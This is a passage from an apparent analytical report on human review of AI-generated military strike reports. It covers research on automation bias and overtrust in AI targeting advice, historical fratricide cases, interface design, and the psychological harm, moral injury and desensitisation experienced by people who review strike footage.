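Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would defer to a machine's advice on whether to kill. They told participants that they were taking part in a simulation of drone warfare, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Each of the 12 trials went as follows:

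1. The participant saw eight aerial images in quick succession, for 0.65 seconds each. Each image carried a symbol that marked it as containing enemies or civilians.
2. One of the images reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, and how confident they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It did so at random, which the participants did not know.
4. The participant could keep or change the answer, and gave a new confidence rating.
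5. The participant decided whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. In both experiments, participants also changed their decision about the missile in more than 60% of these cases.

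The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second, the version most like a targeting screen was a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and participants still reversed 65.1% of their identifications when its verdict differed from theirs.

Participants who changed their minds had initially been less sure. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. Participants were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests they took the task seriously.

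The experiments don't show that most people would kill on a machine's advice, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to resemble military procedure. By the time the robot spoke, the symbol was gone, and participants could check the robot's answer only against their memory. They had no feedback, so they could not learn that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at this task well above their own. They were wrong to believe this without evidence, but a person who sincerely believes it has a reason to defer.

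Someone who has to approve a nomination from a coarse still image, without knowing how often the software is wrong, remains in a similar position.

#### How knowledge of AI affects deference

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether people who know more about AI defer to it less. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. After answering, most received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

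People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short course on AI might therefore make reviewers more likely to defer to AI advice.

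The curve supports that idea less strongly than it appears to. It includes every switch, even sensible ones made after correct advice. The average participant got only 2.65 of five untimed practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to want help. Three-quarters of participants also scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran from 0 to 1, so the low rate for the best informed is based on few people.

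#### West Point cadets

The most relevant recent experiment with military participants used the same aircraft task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

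Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials analysed, including those where the advice was right, against 9.0% for the public. A separate analysis covered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Its estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching their answers nearly twice as often when it had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way.

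The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The public had answered the survey three years earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, against the public's 52%, and adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove that advantage. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure how six months of approving correct labels would affect a cadet. Longer studies are possible; in *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 military cadets worked for three months with a human or robot adviser on tasks that included validating targets.

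The reversal rates in the drone simulation are not directly comparable with the cadets' results. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the machine disagreed with the participant, which partly explains why their rates look far worse. Part of the remaining gap is probably because cadets could look again at the wings and tail on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had nothing to look at.

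In all of these experiments, the machine was wrong much more often than the 2% in the 1,000-report example. It was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the radiology study and about half the time in the others. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This fits the Israeli officer's account that checks on Lavender's targets shrank once people found it was usually right. If the rarity of errors and the machine's reliability both make reviewers less critical, the laboratory figures may understate how often a reviewer would accept one of the 20 wrong reports.

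### Deciding in seconds

Time pressure probably makes deference worse, although the direct evidence is thin. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites work in which time pressure increased people's dependence on AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure. Neither finding establishes a safe minimum review time for decisions like the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza.

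The standard historical case is a pair of shootdowns by US Patriot air-defence batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

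Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units habitually used the automated settings. The crew that hit the Tornado had little independent evidence against the label, and expected a missile to kill them if they hesitated. They could have waited, however, and the inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

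The case closely resembles the work of a supervisor of autonomous drones, who may also have to decide within seconds, but it is a poor match for someone reading a report an hour later.

Crews can also make the opposite mistake and override a system that is right. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Training people only to distrust the machine would have made that outcome more likely.

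### When people and machines do better together

A 2025 systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people rely too little on AI more often than they rely on it too much. The West Point cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the trials analysed, more than ten times as often as they followed wrong advice. The rate among the public was similar (45.1%). Some cadets may simply have been sure of their first answer.

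Whether a person and a machine do better together than either alone depends largely on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer and a piece of checking software each catch 70% of the 20 wrong reports. If they miss errors independently, only 9% will get past both, or about two reports. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second check adds nothing and six errors get through. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of correct reports, again independently, and a flag from either is enough to send a report back, the office will have to look again at about 96 correct ones.

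In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists supported by AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read the scans without it, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The trial shows that adding software to a search for rare targets can raise detection, but it did not test AI alone, so it does not show that radiologists with AI do better than AI by itself. The radiologists could also see the original image, and further tests on patients later showed who was right, whereas a strike reviewer often has neither the original image nor a later check.

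For some tasks, human involvement makes the result worse. F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is safer (Kahn, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, 2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that a person and a machine will make up for each other's weaknesses. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were already making the decisions when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

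### Changing what the reviewer sees first

The most promising changes make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring time to deliberate before the recommendation appears, or showing it only on request.

It is not enough for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. All participants in the drone simulation and the aircraft experiments did this, so those experiments cannot show how much it helped. In the drone simulation, most people abandoned their recorded answer as soon as the machine disagreed, and they had no way to find out which answer was right.

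Warnings can help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with advice from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type, then classified more without it. Earlier work had found that people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it, and warning them about the risk of error reduced this. But in Holbrook's study, the robot told participants that it could be wrong, and most followed it anyway. With a more specific warning, such as "this software has confused pipes with launch tubes", a reviewer would at least know which mistake to look for.

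Explanations can lead reviewers to accept an AI's suggestion without evaluating it, as sometimes happened in research cited by *AI, Take the Wheel*. Confidence scores can also mislead reviewers if the scores are inaccurate. The cadets trusted an adviser more when told it was well tested, which was sensible only if that description was true. An office should therefore display a score of 91% only if about 91 in 100 labels with that score turn out to be right.

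Developers can also make an interface worse even as its test results improve. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, imagines testers who keep distrusting a correct label whenever something that looks like a school bus appears beside the target. The developers remove the object from the display. Testers then agree with the software more often, and their accuracy rises because the software was right. But if the object is a real school bus in a later case, the operator will not see it.

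For the lorry with the irrigation pipes, it would be better to show the reviewer the clip without a label first. The reviewer would write down what was on the lorry's bed, or "can't tell", before seeing the label "rocket launcher". If the reviewer's answer differed from the label, or was "can't tell", the office should hold the report until someone has found another picture of the lorry, rather than ask the same person to judge the same clip again.

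## Protecting reviewers from psychological harm

Careful review often means watching someone die more than once. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each report checks 72 in a shift. With Ukraine's mix of strikes in June 2026, about ten of those reports would show someone being killed or wounded, usually in two videos. In the Kyiv Independent's *You try not to look at the face*, some former Ukrainian drone pilots describe seeing about ten Russian soldiers killed in a day. A reviewer could see roughly as much in a shift, and more than 2,000 such strikes over 220 shifts.

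Nobody appears to have measured how this affects strike reviewers, so the evidence comes from people who watch violent footage in other jobs.

### Four kinds of harm

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow exposure to death, serious injury or the threat of either. People with PTSD relive the event in unwanted memories or nightmares, avoid reminders of it, feel numb or detached, and are constantly on alert. For a diagnosis, the symptoms must last more than a month and cause serious distress or disrupt the person's life. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, point out that DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, counts repeated or extreme exposure at work through pictures and video. A reviewer who has never been near the front can therefore develop PTSD from the job, though most will not. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that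 4% of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop the disorder.

Secondary traumatic stress comes from contact with other people's trauma. Its symptoms, such as exhaustion and intrusive images, resemble those of PTSD. Because DSM-5 counts exposure at work towards a PTSD diagnosis, a severe case may qualify as both. *Work-related stress amongst legal medical doctors* distinguishes it from vicarious trauma, which is a change in someone's beliefs about themselves, other people and the world.

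Burnout is a response to work in general that combines emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of no longer being effective. It can develop in people who never see violent images at work.

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral code. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Drones and the psyche* associates PTSD mainly with fear, and moral injury with guilt and shame. Dmytro Havinskyi, a former pilot, told the Kyiv Independent that he was ordered to kill a badly wounded Russian soldier who was trying to crawl behind cover, and that he dropped a second grenade. "Finishing off the wounded, that's not right," he said, then added that the man would have bled to death anyway and that perhaps he himself was just trying to justify it. He is troubled by something he did rather than by a danger he faced.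 According to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, DSM-5 now lists moral injury among problems that clinicians may treat but that are not mental disorders.

The examples of behaviour in this table are invented.

| Harm | How it might show in a reviewer | Typical questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Has nightmares about one clip and finds reasons not to open similar ones | PTSD Checklist |
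| Secondary traumatic stress | Keeps seeing images from work at home and feels worn out by other people's suffering | Professional Quality of Life Scale, Impact of Event Scale |
| Burnout | Is exhausted before the shift starts and thinks it makes no difference what they mark | Scales for exhaustion, cynicism and effectiveness |
| Moral injury | Keeps going back to a report they accepted, or to a warning that commanders ignored | Moral Injury Outcome Scale |

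A high score on any of these means that a clinician should talk to the person, not that the person has a disorder. An office also needs more than one questionnaire. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) summarises a study of Ukrainians three years into the full-scale war, in which PTSD severity and moral injury correlated at 0.47 to 0.58. At most about a third of the variation in one score went along with variation in the other, so a PTSD questionnaire alone would miss some people with moral injury. (A weakened emotional response to violence, which the next section covers, can accompany PTSD or burnout but can also occur without them.)

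### How common the harm is

The largest surveys of drone crews come from the US Air Force. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares results from 2010 and 2012. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers only crew who had watched at least one traumatic event live. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed two groups of content moderators, one working for an international contractor and the other in the United States, and summarise a 2024 survey of moderators by Spence and colleagues.

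| Group | Sample | High PTSD symptoms | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drone crews, 2010 | 670 (39% responded) | 5% | 20% high distress |
| US drone crews, 2012 | 1,094 (49% responded) | 1.6% | 11% high distress |
| US drone crews who had seen a traumatic event live | 715 | 6.2% | Not given |
| US Air Force intelligence analysts on active duty | 1,717 | Not given | 19% distress, 29% high emotional exhaustion |
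| Content moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | 166 abroad, plus a US study of 45 that included a comparison group | 26% in both | 42% to 49% probable depression |
| Content moderators (Spence and colleagues) | 167 | Not measured | 53% clinical distress |

The first two rows use a version of the PTSD Checklist with 17 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, and count anyone who scored at least 50 in total. The third row uses a newer version for DSM-5, and Gauthier and colleagues used a different questionnaire.

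#### Drone crews

Distress among US crews roughly halved between 2010 and 2012. Chappelle and colleagues suggest that changes after the first survey may have helped, including psychologists inside units and more predictable shifts. But only 42% of respondents in 2012 had been in post for more than two years, compared with 64% in 2010, and people with longer service reported more distress. The first survey was also on paper and the second online. However, the share working evening or night shifts rose from 43% to 82%, which should have increased distress.

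About half the crews did not answer the 2012 survey. If high PTSD symptoms were three times as common among them as among those who did answer, the rate for all crews would be about 3%, double the published figure. Military staff have reasons not to report symptoms. Although the survey was anonymous, commanders sent out the invitations, and some people may have feared for their promotion or security clearance. Tanner Yackley, a former sensor operator on Reaper drones, told the Special Operations Association of America that taking a common type of antidepressant puts operators on "non-flying status". A survey of serving crews also leaves out anyone who has quit because of the work. Peter Lee, who studies British Reaper crews, told the Kyiv Independent that trauma can affect pilots years later.

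Medical records probably miss more people than surveys do. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) found that 4.3% of crew gave survey answers that matched the diagnostic pattern of symptoms. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) compares that figure with less than 1% in military records and 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment. Concealment may not explain the whole gap between the survey and the records, because matching answers on a questionnaire do not amount to a diagnosis. But a review office that counts only diagnoses or sick leave will probably underestimate the harm.

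A recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, claims that PTSD is at least as common among drone crews as among some combat troops. The US Air Force surveys do not support that. Even the review's own figure for US Army drone operators, 8.2% within 24 months, is below the usual range for returning troops. A small Israeli study, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), tested 41 operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. The group's average scores for depression and anxiety were below the diagnostic cut-offs, although a few operators could still have had serious problems.

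Ukrainian drone crews have been interviewed, but there are no reliable rates of psychological harm among them. In August 2026, ZN.UA's *Синдром розірваного неба* said that nobody had yet published a representative study of the mental health of crews who fly first-person-view drones. For *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life*, Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) interviewed 39 former operators between March and June 2026. Most of what they heard, especially from operators who had flown strike missions, contradicted their expectation that working through a screen might make the war feel less real. Interviewees mentioned eye strain, lack of sleep and emotional strain. Situations that risked moral injury included losing comrades, watching the battlefield and being unable to strike.

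Any future survey of reviewers in Ukraine will need a comparison group. The Center for Deployment Psychology summarises a study in which 8.6% of Ukrainians had probable PTSD. If an office in Kyiv found the same rate among its reviewers, it could not attribute that rate to the clips, because its staff also live through air raids and lose relatives.

#### Intelligence analysts

Analysts who watch strikes are the closest military match to reviewers, since they see the footage but do not fire. Prince, Chappelle and colleagues (2012), in *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout*, surveyed US Air Force analysts and found complaints much like those of drone crews. Prince's group later found that analysts had more psychological distress than other staff in the same units, but PTSD symptoms were about equally rare in both groups (2.5% and 2%). If strike reviewers resemble these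 analysts, exhaustion and general distress will be much more common than PTSD. The US defence act for 2026 requires a study of drone crews and intelligence support staff that covers moral injury and burnout as well as PTSD, which may provide better figures.

#### Content moderators and investigators

The moderators' 26% is 16 times the rate among drone crews, but this does not show that their work is 16 times as harmful. Moderators see child abuse and torture as well as killing, and air forces select their crews and give them medical care. Distressed moderators may also have been more willing to answer a survey about distress, though that is unlikely to fully explain the result. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at one company, and Gauthier and colleagues say that it replicated the high distress in the 2024 survey.

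The US part of Gauthier and colleagues' research is small but more rigorous, because trained evaluators interviewed the participants. They rated moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of data labellers and technical support workers, a very large difference. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

Newsroom staff and human-rights investigators who verify atrocity footage do the civilian work most like strike review, but few researchers have studied them. In 2014 Anthony Feinstein and colleagues published a survey of 116 journalists who handled violent images sent in by the public. Those who saw such images more often reported more distress, and distress was more closely linked to the frequency of exposure than to its duration. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that the images caused the distress.

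### Images, hours and understaffing

When the US Air Force asked drone crews in 2012 to name their three main sources of stress at work, the leading answers were too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Nobody gave combat or weapons strikes as a top stressor. Crew working more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely as others to report high distress, and so were those on evening or night shifts. Those working more than 50 hours were also about four times as likely to have high PTSD symptoms, but only 17 people had them, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 11.

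These answers do not show that the images are harmless. A reviewer who complains about the rota every week can still develop PTSD from a single clip. Reviewers who work longer hours also see more footage, so the survey could not separate the effects of tiredness from those of exposure.

The 2019 study of drone crews is more informative because it asked about particular events. Working 51 hours or more still raised the odds of PTSD symptoms, and the odds also rose with the number of times crew had watched enemy forces kill bystanders or had felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. Whether they had expected the risk to bystanders made no difference. An earlier Air Force survey, covered in PBS's *As drone use surges pilots report high stress levels*, also found limited stress from watching deaths on video in general. Its researchers suggested that the few crew members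 at high risk of PTSD had seen close-up video of civilian casualties.

The most plausible reading is that hours, shifts and understaffing cause most of the widespread everyday distress and burnout, while a small number of terrible events, usually involving civilians, cause much of the PTSD, which affects far fewer people. A review office would then need separate protections against each, because a better rota will not help someone who cannot stop thinking about one clip.

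Researchers disagree about how much the amount of exposure matters for moderators. Spence and colleagues found that moderators who saw more disturbing material were more distressed. Gauthier and colleagues argue that exposure alone does not determine the risk. In the groups they studied, people who thought their workplace cared less about staff wellbeing had more depression. Negative thoughts, continuing stress and a habit of avoiding problems predicted both PTSD and depression, including three months later. But negative thoughts are also a symptom of depression, so they may be a sign of the harm rather than its cause. *A model for the assessment care and treatment of suicidal risk* (2026), which concerns US Army intelligence staff, cites research linking distress to both remote combat and graphic media, and says that the effects can build up over time.

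Secrecy adds to the strain, because reviewers may not be allowed to tell their families or friends what they saw. Skorokhod and colleagues cite research from other countries in which drone crews' mental health suffered because they couldn't talk about their work. Some of those crews also went home to ordinary life after every shift. Yackley described paying bills and dealing with a homeowners' association, then having to turn his attention to a mission on the other side of the world.

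Understaffing makes most of these problems worse. If a quarter of an office's reviewers are off sick and the number of reports stays the same, each remaining reviewer has a third more clips to watch and probably works longer hours.

### Signing for a strike that someone else carried out

A reviewer of autonomous strikes signs the report but may not have chosen the target or fired the weapon. Nobody has studied how this affects reviewers, so the rest of this subsection is inferred from other groups.

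Distance from the decision to strike may reduce guilt. Chappelle and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,700 US soldiers in which those who felt responsible for killing had more PTSD symptoms and other emotional problems. A reviewer who opens a strike report an hour after the explosion could not have stopped it. The low rate of PTSD symptoms among intelligence analysts is consistent with this.

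People can feel responsible for a death without having fired, and signing a report may encourage that feeling. Suppose a reviewer accepts a report that misidentifies a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a destroyed rocket launcher. A week later the software makes the same mistake at another farm, and a second driver dies. The reviewer could not have saved the first driver, but might have saved the second by catching the mistake. The officer who approved the first strike has a stronger reason for guilt.

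Reviewers may also feel powerless. In interviews by Skorokhod and colleagues, operators described intense tension and sometimes helplessness when they watched a fight without being able to strike. Someone who reviews footage after a strike can never change what they see. A reviewer with a queue of machine-made reports may also have no contact with anyone the strikes protected, and so may lack two things that seem to help crews. Some Ukrainian operators said radio contact with infantry and other troops kept them connected to reality, and US crews told researchers they took great pride in protecting soldiers on the ground.

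Distrust of superiors is another possible source of harm. In the Ukrainian study of moral injury, feelings of betrayed trust were stronger than feelings of shame. Reviewers may feel betrayed by their superiors if they report a possible war crime, such as a second strike on a wounded man crawling away, and never hear back.

Two inexpensive changes might reduce these risks, although nobody has tested them. The reviewer's signature could cover only what they checked, such as "the clip shows a burning lorry at these coordinates", and not the choice of target. The office could also tell reviewers what happened after they flagged a report. Researchers could find out whether guilt or powerlessness is the bigger problem by asking approvers, drone supervisors and strike-report reviewers the same questions about responsibility, control and trust.

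### Which protections have evidence behind them

Shorter hours, predictable shifts and enough staff have the best support in military research, although that research consists of surveys, which cannot prove cause. A daily limit on violent clips has some support from the link between exposure and distress among moderators. Gauthier and colleagues recommend such a limit, but no study has established a safe number. The limit has to count violent clips separately, because under a cap on total reports one reviewer could see 70 drones shot down in mid-air while another sees 70 dead soldiers.

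An office also has to choose between sharing clips of strikes on people among all its reviewers and assigning them to a special desk. Ukraine's June figures include about 900 such strikes a day, or about ten for each of 93 reviewers. A special desk of 13 people could check them all at five minutes each, but each person would watch about 70 a shift. The evidence that more exposure brings more distress favours sharing the clips. But nobody has ruled out that the first few clips do much of the harm, in which case sharing them would spread that harm to more people. An office that needs a special desk could rotate people through it for short periods and keep violent clips out of their work in between.

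Peer support is popular but has little direct evidence behind it. *Secondary distress in violence researchers* reports a randomised trial in Uganda in which researchers who had interviewed children about violence either attended group debriefings or watched films together. The debriefings did not clearly reduce distress more than the films did, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and time off with colleagues may itself have helped. The US Seventh Air Force describes a drill for intelligence crews in which most members were not skilled in psychological first aid and the standard procedures did not suit a live mission. A support team then wrote a shorter version of the procedures for crew members to use on each other while the mission continued. The Air Force account describes how the team developed the method but does not assess whether it prevents lasting harm.

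Clinicians with security clearance are useful because a reviewer cannot lawfully describe a secret clip to an ordinary therapist. They also know the work, whereas Yackley said he could spend 25 minutes of a 30-minute appointment explaining what a drone is. The US Air Force placed psychologists with top-secret clearance in some units before the 2012 survey. Distress was lower by then, but so much else had changed that the psychologists' contribution is unknown. Clearance will not help much if staff think the clinician reports to their commander. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* asked moderators whether they worried about confidentiality and whether the professional understood the pressures of their role. A review office should ask its own staff both questions.

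The right to refuse a clip has the least evidence behind it, and the case for it is mostly ethical. Avoiding the images that affect them most may also help reviewers, such as a new parent who refuses footage of dead children. But moderators who habitually avoided distress tended to have worse mental health, so someone who refuses often may need treatment more than a different queue. Few people will use the right if a refusal goes on their record or passes the clip to a tired colleague.

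### Hiding detail from someone who has to check it

Civilian experiments suggest that altered images are easier to look at. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises one in which greyscale and blurring improved moderators' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy. In another, moderators could reveal parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced distress further. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) tested several filters on 107 people, mostly journalists and human-rights investigators. A filter that turned photographs into drawings reduced negative feelings by about 30%, and about 97% of responses indicated that the image was still understandable.

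A moderator deciding whether an image is too violent to publish often needs only to understand the scene. A strike reviewer may need to tell a pipe from a launch tube, or an empty hand from one holding a grenade, and blurring removes that detail. Greyscale can hide a red cross on a vehicle or the coloured armband that shows which side a soldier is on. The drawing filter is riskier still, because it redraws the picture and may add or remove something. Many of the investigators who tested it would still have to look at the original, and some suggested viewing the filtered version first to prepare themselves.

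Softening the material can also change people's judgement without making them feel better. *HateBuffer* tested software that rewrote hateful comments in milder words. Participants who read the milder versions rated the comments as less hateful, but their mood was no better than that of people who read the originals. A strike reviewer who sees a blurred figure on the ground might similarly underestimate what happened.

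Automatic blurring can also hide errors if it relies on the software under review. A program that has mistaken a civilian for a soldier could blur the clothing that would have exposed the mistake, and the reviewer would lose this independent evidence without knowing it had been there.

An office can reduce the conflict by deciding what each check needs. Nobody has tested the following proposal on strike reviewers.

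| What the reviewer is checking | What to show first | When to open the original |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place or a possible duplicate | Mission log and still images, with people blurred | If two claims might show the same body |
| The type of vehicle or object | The sharpest frames of the object in colour, with people outside it blurred | If the blur covers part of the object or its load |
| Whether someone is still moving | A small, silent clip with the face blurred | If the small picture leaves it unclear |
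| Whether someone was a civilian, wounded or surrendering | A written warning, then the original in full colour | Always |

Blurring faces removes little useful evidence in most of these checks, since a face seldom shows whether someone was armed or trying to surrender. The exception is a strike on a named person, where the face may be the best evidence that the drone hit the right man. Some pilots already avoid looking at faces. Havinskyi's main rule was never to look at them, because one "could stick with you for the rest of your life".

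Reviewers can also mute the sound with little loss when it adds no useful information. The evidence that muting helps is indirect. Serhii, another former pilot who spoke to the Kyiv Independent, said that working through a screen had spared him the screams of dying soldiers. Reviewers should still be able to turn the sound on, because someone in the clip may be shouting that they surrender.

The system should record whether the reviewer used the filtered clip or the original. A reviewer who cannot answer the question from the filtered clip should open the original or mark the question as unanswered. If the office sets a speed target that discourages reviewers from opening the original, the filter will protect them, but it will also cause more misses.

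## Recognising desensitisation and its effect on judgement

A filter makes a clip easier to watch by removing detail. Repeated viewing can also make violent clips easier to watch through desensitisation, a weakening of the viewer's emotional response. This might spare reviewers some distress, but it might also make them less careful. Several other states look much like desensitisation, and the last column of this table suggests ways to tell them apart, though nobody has validated these methods on strike reviewers.

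| State | What has changed | What might tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Violent images arouse less feeling | The reaction is still weak after a good night's sleep |
| Fatigue | Attention and effort have run down | Work on clips without people suffers equally, and rest helps |
| Burnout | The person is exhausted by the job and cynical about it | Routine paperwork feels just as pointless |
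| Trained calm | The person controls the feeling while working | They can say what disturbed them, and may react later |
| Dehumanisation | The person sees the enemy as less than human | They still react to the dead of their own side |

Trained calm is the hardest to distinguish from desensitisation. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which doctors and other people watched needles pricking hands and feet. Regions involved in feeling pain became active in the other people. In the doctors, regions that support self-control and attention became active instead, which looks like control rather than numbness. But a follow-up study measured brain responses at a finer timescale, and *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* reports that doctors lacked the early response that other people showed after about a tenth of a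 second. A deliberate effort to stay calm could not act that fast, so long practice may turn control into something close to desensitisation.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure desensitisation is to ask people how unpleasant a picture feels, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers also measure heart rate, brain activity and skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly.

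Measures of desensitisation often disagree. Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues (2021), in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, showed videos of faces in pain to 26 senior medical students and 26 people outside medicine. The two groups rated the pain about equally, but the students had weaker responses in two brain regions linked to empathy. *Orienting and Emotional Perception* explains that the heart's response to an emotional picture fades with repetition, while a slow brain wave called the late positive potential stays larger than it is for neutral pictures. In *A case‐by‐case analysis of EPN and LPP components within a “one‐picture‐per‐emotion‐category” protocol*, that wave had not declined after people saw the same picture of a mutilated body 800 times. So a reviewer may still register that an image matters even when their pulse no longer changes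 in response to it.

### How fast the response fades, and whether it returns

Bodily reactions can fade within minutes. *Fluidity of gender identity induced by illusory body-sex change*, an experiment on bodily illusions, measured participants' skin conductance as they faced up to 12 simulated knife threats. A curve based on one divided by the number of threats so far fit the responses well. On that curve, half of the eventual fall comes by the second threat and three-quarters by the fourth.

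In *Repeated Exposure to Media Violence Is Associated with Diminished Response* (2007), Kelly, Grinband and Hirsch scanned 14 people while they watched 24 violent film clips of about two seconds each. Over a session of several minutes, activity fell in a brain region that helps to restrain aggression, but it did not fall in the same way for frightening or neutral clips. The researchers did not track how upset the viewers felt, so the result is only indirect evidence of numbness.

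Evidence of desensitisation over weeks and years comes mainly from self-reports. For *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* (2020), Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues interviewed 22 English police staff who viewed material showing child abuse and extreme violence. Twelve described becoming desensitised. One investigator recalled feeling physically sick at first, but said that after a few weeks the material was "almost nothing really" and that they would happily eat sandwiches while viewing it. Two were uneasy about the change and wondered whether it was altering their sense of right and wrong.

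The reaction can also come back. The police staff still responded strongly to kinds of material they had not seen before. One technician, by then a parent, returned from time away and found images of abused children much harder to view than before. The work may also still be harming people who react weakly at the screen. Nineteen of the 22 described intrusive images or thoughts, and at least nine of them must also have described desensitisation.

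Other evidence suggests that numbness is not inevitable. Cook and Cai (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented social media posts, and those who had moderated longest had the strongest negative experience. Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, had 89 men play a violent or a non-violent version of the same game over two weeks. The violent-game players killed an average of 2,845 characters, but afterwards they found violent pictures no less unpleasant than the other group did. A reviewer who saw ten strikes on people per shift would need about 285 shifts to see that many. But the players knew that nobody had died, and they played for only two weeks, so we can infer little from the experiment about a year of watching real deaths.

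### Psychic numbing and a queue of single deaths

The psychologist Paul Slovic is known for research on psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not keep pace with the number of victims.

Each additional victim can add less concern than the last. Hypothetically, if concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, the first death would add 1 unit of concern and the 88th about 0.05. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work in which people valued saving a life less when it was part of a larger tragedy.

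The other claim is that total concern can fall as the number of people in need grows. Västfjäll and colleagues asked Swedish students to give money to one poor child or to two, each with a name and a photograph. In a hypothetical version, students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. With real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. Slovic argues that people feel more for one person than for a group because one person is easier to picture and pay attention to. But the finding is not fully reliable. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared charity appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in how well they worked.

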